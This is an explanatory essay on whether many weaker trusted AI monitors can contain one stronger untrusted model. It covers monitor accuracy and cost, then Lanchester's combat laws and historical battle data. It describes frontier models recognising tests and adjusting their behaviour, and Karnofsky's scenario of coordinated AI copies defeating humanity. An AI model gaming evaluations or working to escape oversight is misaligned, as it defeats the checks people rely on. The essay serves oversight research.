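# Can Many Weaker Trusted AI Models Contain a Single Stronger Untrusted One?

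## What would it mean for weaker models to contain a stronger one?

AI developers now use some AI models to check the work of others, partly because people cannot read everything the models produce. The checker may well be weaker than the model it checks. Suppose a company has a strong model write its software but is unsure what that model might do. Each time the strong model proposes a change to the code, twenty copies of a cheaper, weaker model read the change and report whether it looks harmful. If enough of them object, the company holds back the change. Each copy is worse at programming than the strong model, and the question is whether using twenty of them makes up for that.

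In research on AI oversight, a trusted model is one that its developers believe will not work against them, often because it is too weak to do so undetected. An untrusted model is more capable and might work against them, even if it has never done anything wrong. The twenty readers are monitors, meaning trusted models that read another model's work and flag what looks harmful. Developers trust a monitor not to sabotage them, but it can still make mistakes, such as misreading code that is too hard for it.

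Containment means keeping an untrusted model from causing serious harm for as long as it is in use. This is a demanding standard because one missed action can be enough to violate it. If a company's monitors catch ninety-nine harmful changes but miss a hundredth that wipes its customer database, the company has failed to contain the model, even though its monitors are good.

### Noticing, judging and stopping

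Suppose one change makes the company's program send customer records to an outside address. A monitor has to notice the new address among several hundred lines of code. A person or model then has to correctly judge whether the address is legitimate, since it may belong to the firm that keeps the company's backups. If it isn't, the company has to stop the change before the program runs and sends the records.

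Some of these jobs can be done without the others. Twenty monitors might flag a model's behaviour, for example, but they don't contain the model if nobody acts on their flags. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out AI research, defines oversight as both understanding what is going on and exercising control over it. Noticing and judging are part of understanding, and stopping is control. The paper also distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves, because an organisation that has the means to oversee its models may still not do so, out of negligence or to save money.

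Containment also depends on when the monitors act. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, March 2026) describes how OpenAI watches the coding agents its staff use (agents are models that take actions with software tools as well as answering questions). A monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's actions and written reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. This arrangement can detect and judge harm, and it can prevent the next harmful session, but it cannot prevent harm in the session under review, however many monitors read it.

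Additional models help most clearly with noticing problems, since one may see a line that another skipped, but it is less certain that they help with judging them. If none of the twenty models can follow the encryption code, their combined judgment may be little better than a single model's.

A monitor's performance can be measured by its hit rate, the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. Neither means much alone, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose the strong model makes 10,000 changes in a year, ten of them harmful. A monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag, on average, eight harmful changes and about 200 harmless ones. Someone must then review about 208 changes to find the eight harmful ones.

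The risk also depends on what the company does after the monitor catches a harmful change. If the company keeps using the model, and the monitor has the same 80% chance of catching each harmful change, the probability of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one gets through about 89% of the time. If the company instead withdraws the model after the first confirmed catch, the same monitor lets a harmful change through only if it misses the first one, which happens 20% of the time.

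### Why trust the weaker model?

One reason to trust a weaker model more than a stronger one is that doing serious harm under inspection takes skill. Developers can rely on a model that lacks this skill without having to determine what it would do with it.

The other reason is that testing may not reveal a bad model. Developers learn how a model behaves largely by testing it, and a test is informative only if a bad model would probably fail it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts. It explains that present oversight methods largely work but depend on properties of today's models that may not last, such as their limited ability to game evaluations. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are already increasingly able to recognise a test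 and adjust their behaviour to it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that before testing, a developer gives each of two models a 10% chance of being disposed to cause harm, and that a harmless model always passes. If a harmful weak model would pass only 5% of the time, then a pass brings the developer's estimate for the weak model down to about 0.6%. If a harmful strong model could recognise the tests and pass 80% of the time, a pass brings the estimate for the strong model down only to about 8%. The two models have identical records, and the developer has good reason to trust one of them far more. (The percentages are made up; only the direction of the effect comes from the evidence on test recognition.)

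Stronger models do not necessarily behave worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. A developer can therefore have more evidence that its models behave well while being less able to confirm it.

A monitor that is trusted because it is weak is also limited by that weakness in what it can catch. The trust doesn't last indefinitely either, because small models improve too. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* presents the company's newest small model as a significant step up from the last one in coding and in work as an agent. A developer who trusted the old model because it was weak would have to reassess whether to trust the new one.

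### What twenty readers cost

At late-2026 prices, many copies of a weak model can cost less than one copy of a strong model. Developers pay by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word, and the rate is higher for text the model writes than for text it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic built for high-volume work such as classification, costs $0.10 and $0.50, so the stronger model is 80 times as expensive per token. OpenAI's prices have the same ratio. Its *Flagship models* price list puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and the company charges $0.10 and $0.50 for the small GPT-6 Luna. The two Anthropic models are only an example of a strong and a weak model, and their prices don't indicate whether either deserves trust.

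Anthropic's *Pricing* page includes a sample one-hour coding session in which a model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. At Fable's rates, those tokens cost $1.00. Using a second copy of Fable as a monitor, which would read all 65,000 tokens and write a 1,000-token verdict, would cost 56 cents. One copy of Haiku could do the same for 0.7 cents, so twenty copies would cost 14 cents, a quarter of the price of the Fable monitor.

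The price advantage shrinks for long texts. Above 100,000 tokens, Haiku's rates rise fivefold while Fable's stay the same, and the ratio falls to 16 to 1. Twenty copies of Haiku then cost more than one copy of Fable, unless the company uses caching, a discount for sending a model the same text again within a few minutes. Twenty monitors of one change read the same text, so the company pays a quarter more than usual for the first monitor's input and a tenth of the usual rate for the other nineteen.

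| Text each monitor reads | One Fable 5.2 reader | Twenty Haiku 5.5 readers | Twenty Haiku 5.5 readers, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 tokens | $0.56 | $0.14 | $0.03 |
| 200,000 tokens | $1.64 | $2.05 | $0.37 |

Prices are an imperfect guide to what the models cost to run, and they change often. They also leave out the cost of the people who deal with the flags, which at 208 flagged changes a year might well be more than the cost of the monitors. Still, it seems that a company that can afford a strong model to write its code can usually afford many weak ones to read it, though it may not choose to at scale. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it said came at "significant compute cost".

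### Measuring the gap in ability

The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the untrusted model and a single monitor. A common way to put a number on such a gap comes from chess. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a skill score whose differences predict the chance that one player beats another. If the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the weaker player wins with probability

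p = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)).

Equal players have a gap of zero, and the formula gives one half. At a gap of 400 the power of ten is 10 itself, so p is 1/11, or about 9%. At 200 points the weaker side's chance is about 24%, and at 800 it is about 1%. Every further 400 points makes the odds against the weaker side ten times longer. (In games with draws, p is an expected score that counts a draw as half a win.)

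Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to AI oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They set up games in which one model tries to get past oversight and another, typically weaker, tries to stop it. They recorded how often each side won in every pairing of models and found the ratings that best fit the results. They note that the base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are only conventions inherited from chess.

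The procedure rates each model separately in each role, which makes sense because checking code for signs of harm is a different task from writing harmful code that looks good, and one may be easier than the other. A model that trails by 400 points in general ability might trail by more or less as a monitor. The 9% figure therefore applies only to tasks where the monitor's rating is also 400 points below the attacker's.

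If we take that figure as given, each of twenty monitors has a 1 in 11 chance of catching a harmful change. If their chances are independent and one catch is enough, the probability that at least one monitor succeeds is 1 − (10/11)^20, or about 85%. If all twenty make the same mistakes, which may be especially likely for copies of one model, the probability stays at about 9%. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which increase with the number of monitors when a single flag is enough to hold a change. Twenty weak monitors could therefore be nearly as good as a strong one or hardly better than one weak one, and the Elo formula alone isn't enough to tell which.

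### Numbers against quality

Intuitions conflict about whether many weak agents can beat a few strong ones, and comparing average winnings does not settle the question. Suppose twenty weak agents each have a 1 in 11 chance of winning one unit of some resource, while one strong agent has a 10 in 11 chance of winning a larger prize. The weak agents together win about 1.8 units on average. They do better than the strong agent if its prize is worth less than two units, and worse if it is worth more. The outcome therefore depends on how much the strong agent can take at once. In the coding case that could be a great deal, because a single unnoticed change might expose every record the company holds. Some rules in military theory favour larger groups more, above all Lanchester's square law, under which a group's strength grows with the square of its size.

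*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes a strong case that AIs no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity, by outnumbering us and gathering more resources. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk had imagined a machine far cleverer than any person. The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Copies that earned money could then pay for more copies.

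Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another against humanity and leaves the reasons to later posts. The figures come from a simplified model in which such an AI arrives around 2036. But the point about copying depends on neither assumption, and it complicates the idea of many weak models watching a single strong one, because the strong side may also have many models. A strong model is a computer file, and its owner can run as many copies as the budget allows. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can also coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, which are helper models that it gives parts of a task.

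"Single" therefore has to mean one trained model, however many copies of it are running. As long as the company controls the computers that run both the strong model and the monitors, it can add copies without reducing the number of monitors on each change. If it runs a thousand copies and still assigns twenty monitors to every change, its monitoring bill grows in proportion to the work. But there are also a thousand times as many changes, which gives the monitors many more chances to miss something. A monitor that reads one change also sees only one copy's share of what the copies are doing together. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have acquired their own servers, so the company would no longer set the ratio of monitors to models.

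## How do Lanchester's combat equations trade numbers against strength?

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester first published the argument behind the square law in a magazine in October 1914, early in the First World War, and then in *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). He wanted to explain why generals gain so much by concentrating their forces. He observed that a swordsman usually faces one opponent at a time, however many more stand behind, but a whole enemy line can fire at one rifleman at once. With rifles, the larger side's extra men can therefore fight from the start.

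M. Osipov derived the same equations, apparently independently, in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, published in a Russian military journal in 1915. The translators of the 1995 English version could find out almost nothing about him. They credit two American naval officers with earlier work. Jehu Chase derived similar results in 1902, in a paper that stayed secret until 1972, and Bradley Fiske published a version in 1905 that works through a battle step by step.

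Lanchester's equations show how the value of numbers depends on the way a fight works. They describe soldiers and guns, and whether they fit monitors reading code is a separate question. Suppose a single strong fighter puts opponents out of action 100 times as fast as a weak fighter does. This multiple is the quality ratio, q. An even match then takes between 10 and 10,000 weak fighters, depending on which of the rules below applies, and under one rule no number is enough.

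### The square law

Osipov starts with two lines of equally skilled riflemen, 1,000 against 800. Each rifleman hits an average of 0.04 enemies per unit of time, so in the first unit the larger side loses 32 men and the smaller side loses 40. That leaves 968 against 760, which increases the larger side's lead from 25% to 27%. After another unit, the lead is 30%. The smaller side loses men faster, so its fire weakens and the larger side's losses shrink. If the 800 fight to the last man, 600 of the 1,000 remain.

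To put this in general terms, let m be the number of weak fighters and n the number of strong ones. Each weak fighter puts opponents out of action at rate b and each strong one at rate a, so q = a/b. The losses are then

dm/dt = −a·n

dn/dt = −b·m.

Each side's rate of loss depends only on how many enemies are firing and how good they are. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves

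dm/dn = a·n/(b·m), or b·m·dm = a·n·dn.

Integrating both sides from the start of the fight, when the numbers are m₀ and n₀, gives

b(m₀² − m²) = a(n₀² − n²).

Rearranged, this means that b·m² − a·n² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive, the strong side must run out first, because the expression would be negative if the weak side had run out. A group's fighting strength is therefore its members' individual effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. The two sides are evenly matched when b·m₀² = a·n₀², so when the weak side has √q times as many fighters. If q = 100, ten weak fighters match one strong fighter.

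Lanchester illustrated the proof for equally good fighters with two squares, one for each army, whose sides represent the number of fighters. As the battle goes on, both squares shrink by equal areas, so the difference between their areas stays constant. When the smaller square vanishes, the side of the remaining square gives the number of survivors.

Ten fighters can match one who is a hundred times better than any of them. Lanchester explained this with machine guns. If a machine-gunner can do as much damage as 16 riflemen in the same time, then under the square law it takes 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so you would get by dividing 1,000 by 16. With 250 gunners against 1,000 riflemen, four riflemen can fire at each gunner, so each gunner lasts only a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does the work of four riflemen instead of 16. Similarly, the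 strong fighter with q = 100 faces ten guns and survives a tenth as long as it would against one, which cuts its advantage from a hundredfold to tenfold.

A larger group thus has two advantages, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more people. A more effective fighter fires more or better shots but is still one target. MacKay (2005) points out in *Lanchester combat models* that planners who forget this can overrate good weapons. Suppose they have 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, count each tank as 30 soldiers, and treat the force as 1,600 units. Squaring that gives a strength of 2.56 million, which is too high because it counts each tank as 30 targets. The correct method squares the true number of units, 1,020, and multiplies by their average effectiveness, about 1.57, which gives 1.63 million.

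The advantage also disappears if the larger group arrives in pieces. In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 meets armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn. The odds are even, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join up first, their combined strength is nearly double that of the 50,000. Similarly, ten weak fighters who attack our strong fighter one after another have a total strength of 10 × 1², or 10, instead of the 10², or 100, they would have together. A hundred of them would have to attack one at a time to match the strong fighter.

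The law holds only under fairly special conditions. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), an extension of the equations, the two forces must be exposed to each other, every unit must be able to target the enemy directly, and neither side can get reinforcements. The fighters must also find new targets as quickly when few enemies remain as when there are many, and neither side can retreat. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of mathematical lecture notes, reports that the political scientist Joshua Epstein objected to this last condition because real armies often give up ground to reduce their losses.

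### Duels and unaimed fire

If the strong fighter stands in a narrow passage where only one opponent can reach it, most of the crowd has to wait. Lanchester described this kind of fighting in words, and the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge later turned it into equations in their work on ants. The number of duels going on at any moment equals the size of the smaller group, written min(m, n), so

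dm/dt = −a·min(m, n)

dn/dt = −b·min(m, n).

Dividing one by the other now gives dm/dn = a/b. The numbers have dropped out, and integrating leaves

b(m₀ − m) = a(n₀ − n).

Under this linear law, a group's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its number of fighters. The strong fighter trades at 100 to 1 throughout, so 100 weak fighters are an even match for it. Additional fighters help only by replacing those who fall.

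Lanchester illustrated the older kind of warfare with Macaulay's lines about a narrow path where a thousand "may well be stopped by three". To match the thousand in duels, each of the three would have to be about 333 times as strong as each attacker, compared with about 111,000 times in the open, where everyone can fire at once.

Unaimed fire leads to the same law for a different reason. Suppose each side shoots into an area where it knows the enemy to be, without seeing anyone in particular. The number of hits then depends on how many people are shooting and also on how many are in the area, because bullets that land among fewer people hit fewer of them. The equations become

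dm/dt = −a·m·n

dn/dt = −b·m·n,

where a and b now measure the chance of hitting each person in the area. Dividing again gives a/b, so the rest of the derivation is the same. A larger group still fires more shots, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, and one of the two advantages of numbers is gone.

This holds only if the area stays the same size. If the survivors bunch together so that the area shrinks in proportion to their numbers, and the enemy keeps its fire on them, each shot is as likely to hit someone as before. The square law then applies again, even though nobody is aiming at individuals. Which law applies depends on whether a group becomes harder to hit as it gets smaller.

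The distance between two armies can therefore change which one should win. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen, with each gun again worth 16 rifles. At long range, where both sides fire into an area, the gunners should win because their strength is 1,600 against 1,200. At close range, where everyone can aim, the riflemen should win even if half of them die on the way, since their strength is still 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000. The riflemen therefore urgently need to get closer, which Lanchester found surprising given how deadly the machine guns are.

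The rule can also differ between the two sides. In 1962 the analyst Deitchman modelled an ambush in which the hidden side aims at its targets and the visible side can only fire into the area where the ambushers are hiding. The hidden side's strength grows in proportion to its numbers, while the visible side's grows with the square of its numbers. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* gives an example with ten ambushers and a hundred people in the open. If being hidden makes each ambusher a thousand times as effective, the ambushers win with five survivors.

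Modern writers usually distinguish these cases. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) uses one linear law for hand-to-hand fighting, another for indirect fire, and the square law for direct fire. It also compares Lanchester's equations to Newton's second law of motion. That comparison seems too generous, because which equations apply depends on how people fight, and someone has to decide that before using them to predict anything.

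### The logarithmic law

Under the square law, a side's losses depend on the size of the enemy. They could instead depend on the side's own size. Imagine several tanks advancing on a single one, with the first loss going to whichever tank an enemy spots first. If every tank is equally easy to spot, ten tanks are ten times as likely as one to suffer that loss. In its simplest form, the rule is

dm/dt = −a·m

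dn/dt = −b·n.

Each side then loses a fixed fraction of its fighters in a given time, and neither fraction depends on how many fighters there are on either side. Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, use a more complicated version in which the losses are a·m²·n and b·m·n². The fight runs at a different speed, but dividing the two equations gives dm/dn = (a/b)·(m/n) in both versions. Integrating gives logarithms where the other laws had squares or plain numbers:

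ln(m₀/m) = q·ln(n₀/n).

With q = 100, by the time the strong side has lost 1% of its force, the weak side has 0.99^100 of its own left, or about 37%. This is true whether it began with a thousand fighters or a billion. If a side gives up after losing some fixed fraction of its force, the better fighters win and numbers are irrelevant. (Waiting for the weak side to shrink to its last fighter would not help much, since it would need to start with 2^100 fighters to have one left when the strong side was down to half.)

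*On the “Logarithmic Law” of Attrition and its Application to Tank Combat* reports that the first kill seemed to follow the law in Second World War fights between one tank and several.

### Strength that protects its owner

In all the equations so far, a strong fighter may kill a hundred times as fast as a weak one, but a single hit has the same effect on both. This makes sense for guns, which rarely block incoming bullets. In Lanchester's words, "the enemy is prevented from killing you by your killing him first".

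An ant with larger jaws and a thicker body is better at killing and also harder to kill. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) argued in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* that the equations should account for both advantages, and that losses in close fighting should depend on the size of both groups. Ten archers may hit as many people per minute whether they face 40 opponents or 100, but ants have to meet before they can bite, and they meet more often when either group is larger.

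Their general form has one exponent for numbers, θ (theta), and another for individual strength, λ (lambda). With the same letters as before, a natural version of it is

dm/dt = −(a/b^(λ−1))·m^(2−θ)·n

dn/dt = −(b/a^(λ−1))·n^(2−θ)·m.

The factor m^(2−θ) in the first equation describes how the weak group's own size affects its losses. At θ = 2 the factor equals 1, so size has no such effect, as in the square law. It becomes m at θ = 1, as with unaimed fire, and m² at θ = 0, as in the logarithmic law. The factor b^(λ−1) describes how much fighters' own strength protects them. At λ = 1 it gives no protection, and at λ = 2 a fighter's own strength reduces its losses as much as the enemy's strength increases them.

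Dividing the equations and integrating, in the same way as before, shows that b^λ·m^θ − a^λ·n^θ stays constant as long as θ is above zero. The sides are even when

m₀/n₀ = q^(λ/θ).

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier answers for q = 100, which are 10 weak fighters for θ = 2 and 100 for θ = 1. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, it takes 100², or 10,000, weak fighters to match the strong one. The strong fighter kills a hundred times as fast and, under the same attack, lasts a hundred times as long. These advantages multiply because it keeps killing at the faster rate for as long as it lasts. Protection can cancel the benefit of concentrated fire. With θ = 2 and λ = 2, everyone can attack at once, but it still takes 100 weak fighters to match the strong one, as many as in duels without protection.

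Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons concluded that group size probably matters less for most social animals than it did for the armies Lanchester had in mind. However, they also noted that two animals may be more than twice as dangerous as one if the first can hold an opponent still while the second attacks. That advantage would appear before any animal had died, whereas the square law's effect on casualties builds up as the smaller side's fire weakens.

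### Limits on ganging up

Under the square law, the hundredth attacker adds as much to the attack as the first. This can hardly be true when the attackers have to touch their opponent, since there isn't room for a hundred of them. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons therefore replaced the unlimited effect of outnumbering with one that levels off. If r is the number of attackers per opponent, the death rate of those under attack is proportional to

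g(r) = K·r/(A + r).

K is the maximum, and A is the ratio at which the attackers reach half of it. With A = 3, one attacker per opponent achieves a quarter of the maximum, three achieve half, and ten achieve about 77%, which is only about three times what one achieves.

The lecture notes *Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals* work out which side wins under this rule. For one strong fighter against N weak ones, the match is even when

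N(1 + A·N)/(A + N) = q^λ.

With q = 100, A = 3 and λ = 1, this becomes N² − 33N − 100 = 0, whose positive solution is about 36. Even a gradual limit therefore more than triples the number needed under the square law. For large crowds, the left side of the equation is close to A·N, so the required number grows in proportion to q, as in the linear law, but is about a third as large. If strength also protects its owner, so that λ = 2, the required number under the same limit is about 3,336.

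A strict limit on how many fighters can attack at once leads to a similar result. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which ants of a weaker species attacked stronger ones in twos and threes but never in larger groups. If at most three weak fighters can attack our strong fighter at a time, the crowd kills at three times the rate of a single weak fighter, while the strong one kills at a hundred times that rate. The crowd then loses 100/3 fighters in killing the strong one, so about 33 make an even match.

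*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) includes chance and a limit on each group's killing power. The square law holds when the groups are small compared with that limit, and the result approaches the linear law when they are much larger. A group can therefore get the full benefit of its numbers up to some size, after which additional members are mostly waiting to fight.

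Even with guns, a very large crowd may be unable to use its numbers. MacKay considers a small, advanced force surrounded by so many opponents that it easily finds targets, while most of the crowd has no clear shot. In his equations, the small force loses people only in proportion to its own size. Suppose 100 fighters with q = 100 face 5,000 weak ones. Under the square law, the weak side wins and keeps about 4,900 of its members. Under MacKay's equations, the weak side is down to about 1,840 by the time the strong side has lost half its force. MacKay expects the ordinary equations to apply once the crowd has thinned out, so the weak side may still win, but with far heavier losses.

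### How many are enough?

| Rule | Weak fighters needed when q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law (θ = 2, λ = 1) | about 3 | 10 | about 32 |
| Diminishing returns (A = 3, λ = 1) | 5 | about 36 | about 336 |
| Linear law (θ = 1, λ = 1) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strength also protects (θ = 1, λ = 2) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithmic law (θ = 0) | no number | no number | no number |

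The differences between the rules grow with the quality ratio, q. The square and linear laws differ by a factor of about three at q = 10 and about 32 at q = 1,000. Choosing the wrong law can therefore matter more than misestimating q. For example, if q is really 200 rather than an estimated 100, the square law's answer rises only from 10 to 14.

These figures assume that a fighter wears down gradually, so that one that is half worn down fights at half power. Lanchester warned that a law based on averages cannot hold exactly for small numbers, and here one side has a single fighter. Suppose instead that the strong fighter keeps its full power until a single hit kills it. While ten weak fighters remain, they score 10 hits for every 100 the strong fighter scores, so the next hit kills the strong fighter with probability 10/110. With nine left the probability is 9/109, and so on down to one.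 Multiplying the strong fighter's chances of surviving each stage gives it a 59% chance of beating all ten. Its chance is 53% against eleven, 47% against twelve, and 14% against twenty.

Ten was therefore a good estimate. Chance matters more in duels, where the strong fighter wins each with probability 100/101. It still kills 100 opponents on average before it dies, but a few very long runs raise that average, so about 70 weak fighters have an even chance of beating it.

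Under every rule in the table except the logarithmic law, the weak side can win by adding enough fighters. It needs q^(λ/θ) of them, which is finite for any finite q as long as θ is above zero. Even with diminishing returns, N^θ keeps growing as N does, so it eventually passes any value of q^λ. The number needed may still be far more than anyone could assemble, especially when θ is small. With θ = 0.1 and λ = 1, matching one fighter with q = 100 would take 100^10, or 10^20, fighters.

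All of this depends on each weak fighter doing at least some damage. If b is zero, as it would be for riflemen whose bullets cannot get through a tank's armour, then dn/dt is also zero and the strong side never loses anything. The quality ratio is infinite, so no number of riflemen is enough, even under the square law. But if each rifleman had a one in a million chance of hitting a weak spot, and that made the tank a million times as effective as a rifleman, a thousand riflemen would match it under the square law and a million under the linear law.

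## What have real battles shown about numbers against quality?

The combat laws give very different answers for the same fighters, so it helps to know which one real fights follow. Historians have casualty figures for more than a thousand battles, and biologists have staged ant fights with numbers they chose. The historical record gives the square law little support. The ant fights show that greater numbers help more in the open than among obstacles, which may partly explain why the historical support is weak.

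### Three centuries of land battles

*Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Rubio-Campillo, 2016) tested four models of combat against more than a thousand land battles from 1620 to 1905. If the square law describes gunfire, it should fit better as weapons gain range and more soldiers can fire at once. To check this, Rubio-Campillo split the battles into four periods, from the armies of pikemen and musketeers to the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War.

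Three of the models were the linear, square and logarithmic laws. The fourth added fatigue to the logarithmic law by dividing both sides' loss rates by log(e + t), where t is the number of time steps since the battle began. The divisor is 1 at the start and about 2.5 after ten steps, so losses gradually slow.

Each run simulated every battle in a period. For each battle, the program started both armies at their historical sizes and randomly drew one side's advantage in fighting value (its quality ratio). It then applied one of the models until either army had lost as many men as it did in reality, and compared the simulated losses with the recorded ones. Rubio-Campillo did a million runs for each model in each period, varying both the average advantage (from 0 to 5) and how much the advantage differed from battle to battle. The runs that came closest to the recorded losses show which model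 fits best and with what advantage.

The fatigue model fit best in every period. Among the 500 closest runs, the only other model to appear was the logarithmic law, and only for the seventeenth century. When Rubio-Campillo kept up to 50,000 runs, the linear law also appeared, but the square law never did. All four models fit worst in the period of the Napoleonic Wars, when tactics were changing quickly.

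This is weak evidence that fatigue itself matters. Both armies tire at the same rate in the model, so fatigue slows the fight without changing how one side's losses relate to the other's. The comparison uses each battle's losses but not how long it lasted, so the fatigue model and the plain logarithmic law should fit about equally well. The fatigue model may fit better only because the simulation moves in steps, and fatigue makes the later steps smaller, so a simulated battle can stop closer to the recorded losses. More importantly, both of the best models are logarithmic, which means the share of its men an army loses doesn't depend on how many men either side has.

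The estimated average advantage fell from about 2.4 in the first period to 1.9 in the middle two and 1.6 in the last. With an advantage of 2.4, the worse side has lost about 12% of its men by the time the better side has lost 5%. With an advantage of 1.6, it has lost about 8%. Rubio-Campillo suggests that standard training and mass production made soldiers more alike, so numbers came to matter more. It seems plausible that they made soldiers more alike, but it doesn't follow from a logarithmic model that numbers then matter more, however small the advantage is.

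The estimates also depend on how Rubio-Campillo labelled the two sides. In each battle, the army that lost the smaller share of its men is counted as having the advantage. Because the shares are almost never equal, the average advantage would probably be above 1 even if all soldiers were equally good and luck determined the losses. The labelling may also favour the logarithmic law, because under that law the better soldiers always lose the smaller share, whereas under the square law a large army of worse soldiers can. Charles Allen found in 1990 that the logarithmic law fitted best, but he used the same list of battles, so his result is not independent support.

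### Casualties in the Second World War

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations*, a collection of posts from a group that compiles databases of battles, includes a 1977 study by the physicist Janice Fain. She analysed 60 engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days. Her method came from a 1962 study by D. Willard of battles between 1618 and 1905. It fits a straight line,

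log(n_c/m_c) = log E + g·log(m₀/n₀),

where m₀ and n₀ are the two sides' starting numbers, m_c and n_c are their casualties, and E reflects how effective they are. The slope g shows how much being larger helps an army inflict more casualties than it suffers. When casualties are small compared with the armies, the loss equations give a slope of 1 under the square law, 0 under the linear law and −1 under the logarithmic law. (Fain's text gives 0 for the square law and 1 for the linear law, which does not match the equation she uses.)

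Willard found slopes between −0.27 and −0.87, mostly around −0.5, and Fain found −0.59, both between the linear and logarithmic laws. A slope of −0.5 corresponds to an exponent for numbers, θ, of 0.5. An army would then need four times as many troops to match opponents who are twice as effective, compared with 1.4 times as many under the square law. Willard found the negative slopes disconcerting because they imply that troops get better at causing casualties as their own numbers fall. He concluded that the results did not justify using the equations for large battles.

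The exact slope may not mean much. The correlation in Fain's data was only −0.26, so the ratio of the two forces' sizes accounted for about 7% of the variation in the casualty ratio. When Fain replaced the headcounts with scores that also reflected weapons, terrain, defensive positions and sometimes morale, the slope changed to +0.47, about halfway between the linear and square laws. Perhaps the smaller forces in Italy often had better ground or weapons, which hid some of the value of numbers. But the scores rest partly on the analysts' judgment, and they still accounted for only about 9% of the variation.

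Fain learned more by grouping the engagements by how the defenders had prepared. In attacks on fortified positions, the attackers' losses seemed to follow the square law, while the defenders' losses seemed to follow the linear law. This is the pattern in Deitchman's model of an ambush, with the defenders as the hidden side. The defenders' killing rate was almost three times the attackers'. For hastier defences the pattern was apparently reversed, which is harder to explain. Fain called these conclusions very tentative, and she chose the better-fitting law for each case partly by eye.

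The best-known success for Lanchester's equations is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, which found that they fit the American casualties reasonably well. The battle came unusually close to meeting the equations' conditions because the Japanese defenders could neither leave the island nor get reinforcements. Even so, matching one side's casualties in one battle is a fairly easy test. A later study of Korean War battles came within 1 to 13% of the true casualties, but its method of choosing the killing rates forced the model to match the record at the beginning and end of each battle.

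The equations have fitted longer campaigns less well. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested them against daily records of the 1943 tank battle of Kursk and the 1944 German offensive in the Ardennes. No version with constant killing rates fitted well. The Dupuy Institute, whose staff compiled both sets of records, considers the equations' failure settled, though it also promotes its own combat model. Fain's milder explanation for such failures is that the equations may describe periods of fighting but not the days when most units are waiting or moving.

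Osipov derived the equations in 1915. According to the Institute, even he settled on a power of 3/2, which is weaker than a square law, after testing them against past battles.

### Who wins?

An army can lose more men than its enemy and still take the ground it wanted, so casualties alone don't show who won. The Institute also counted wins and losses in 564 engagements. The results below assume that its force ratios are attackers divided by defenders, as in Fain's data.

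| Period | Wins by attackers with equal or larger forces | Wins by attackers with smaller forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1699 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| 1700–1799 | 25 of 36 (69%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| 1800–1899 | 47 of 85 (55%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |
| 1900–1920 | 69 of 99 (70%) | 13 of 26 (50%) |
| 1937–1945 | 104 of 137 (76%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| 1967–1973 | 17 of 28 (61%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
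| All | 278 of 408 (68%) | 89 of 156 (57%) |

Larger attackers won more often overall, but by only 11 percentage points, and in two of the six periods smaller attackers did better. Some of the groups are small, so the differences between periods may be partly chance. Still, if numbers usually decided battles, the gap should be much wider. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces, such as by spreading out and taking cover, explains modern battles better than its size or technology.

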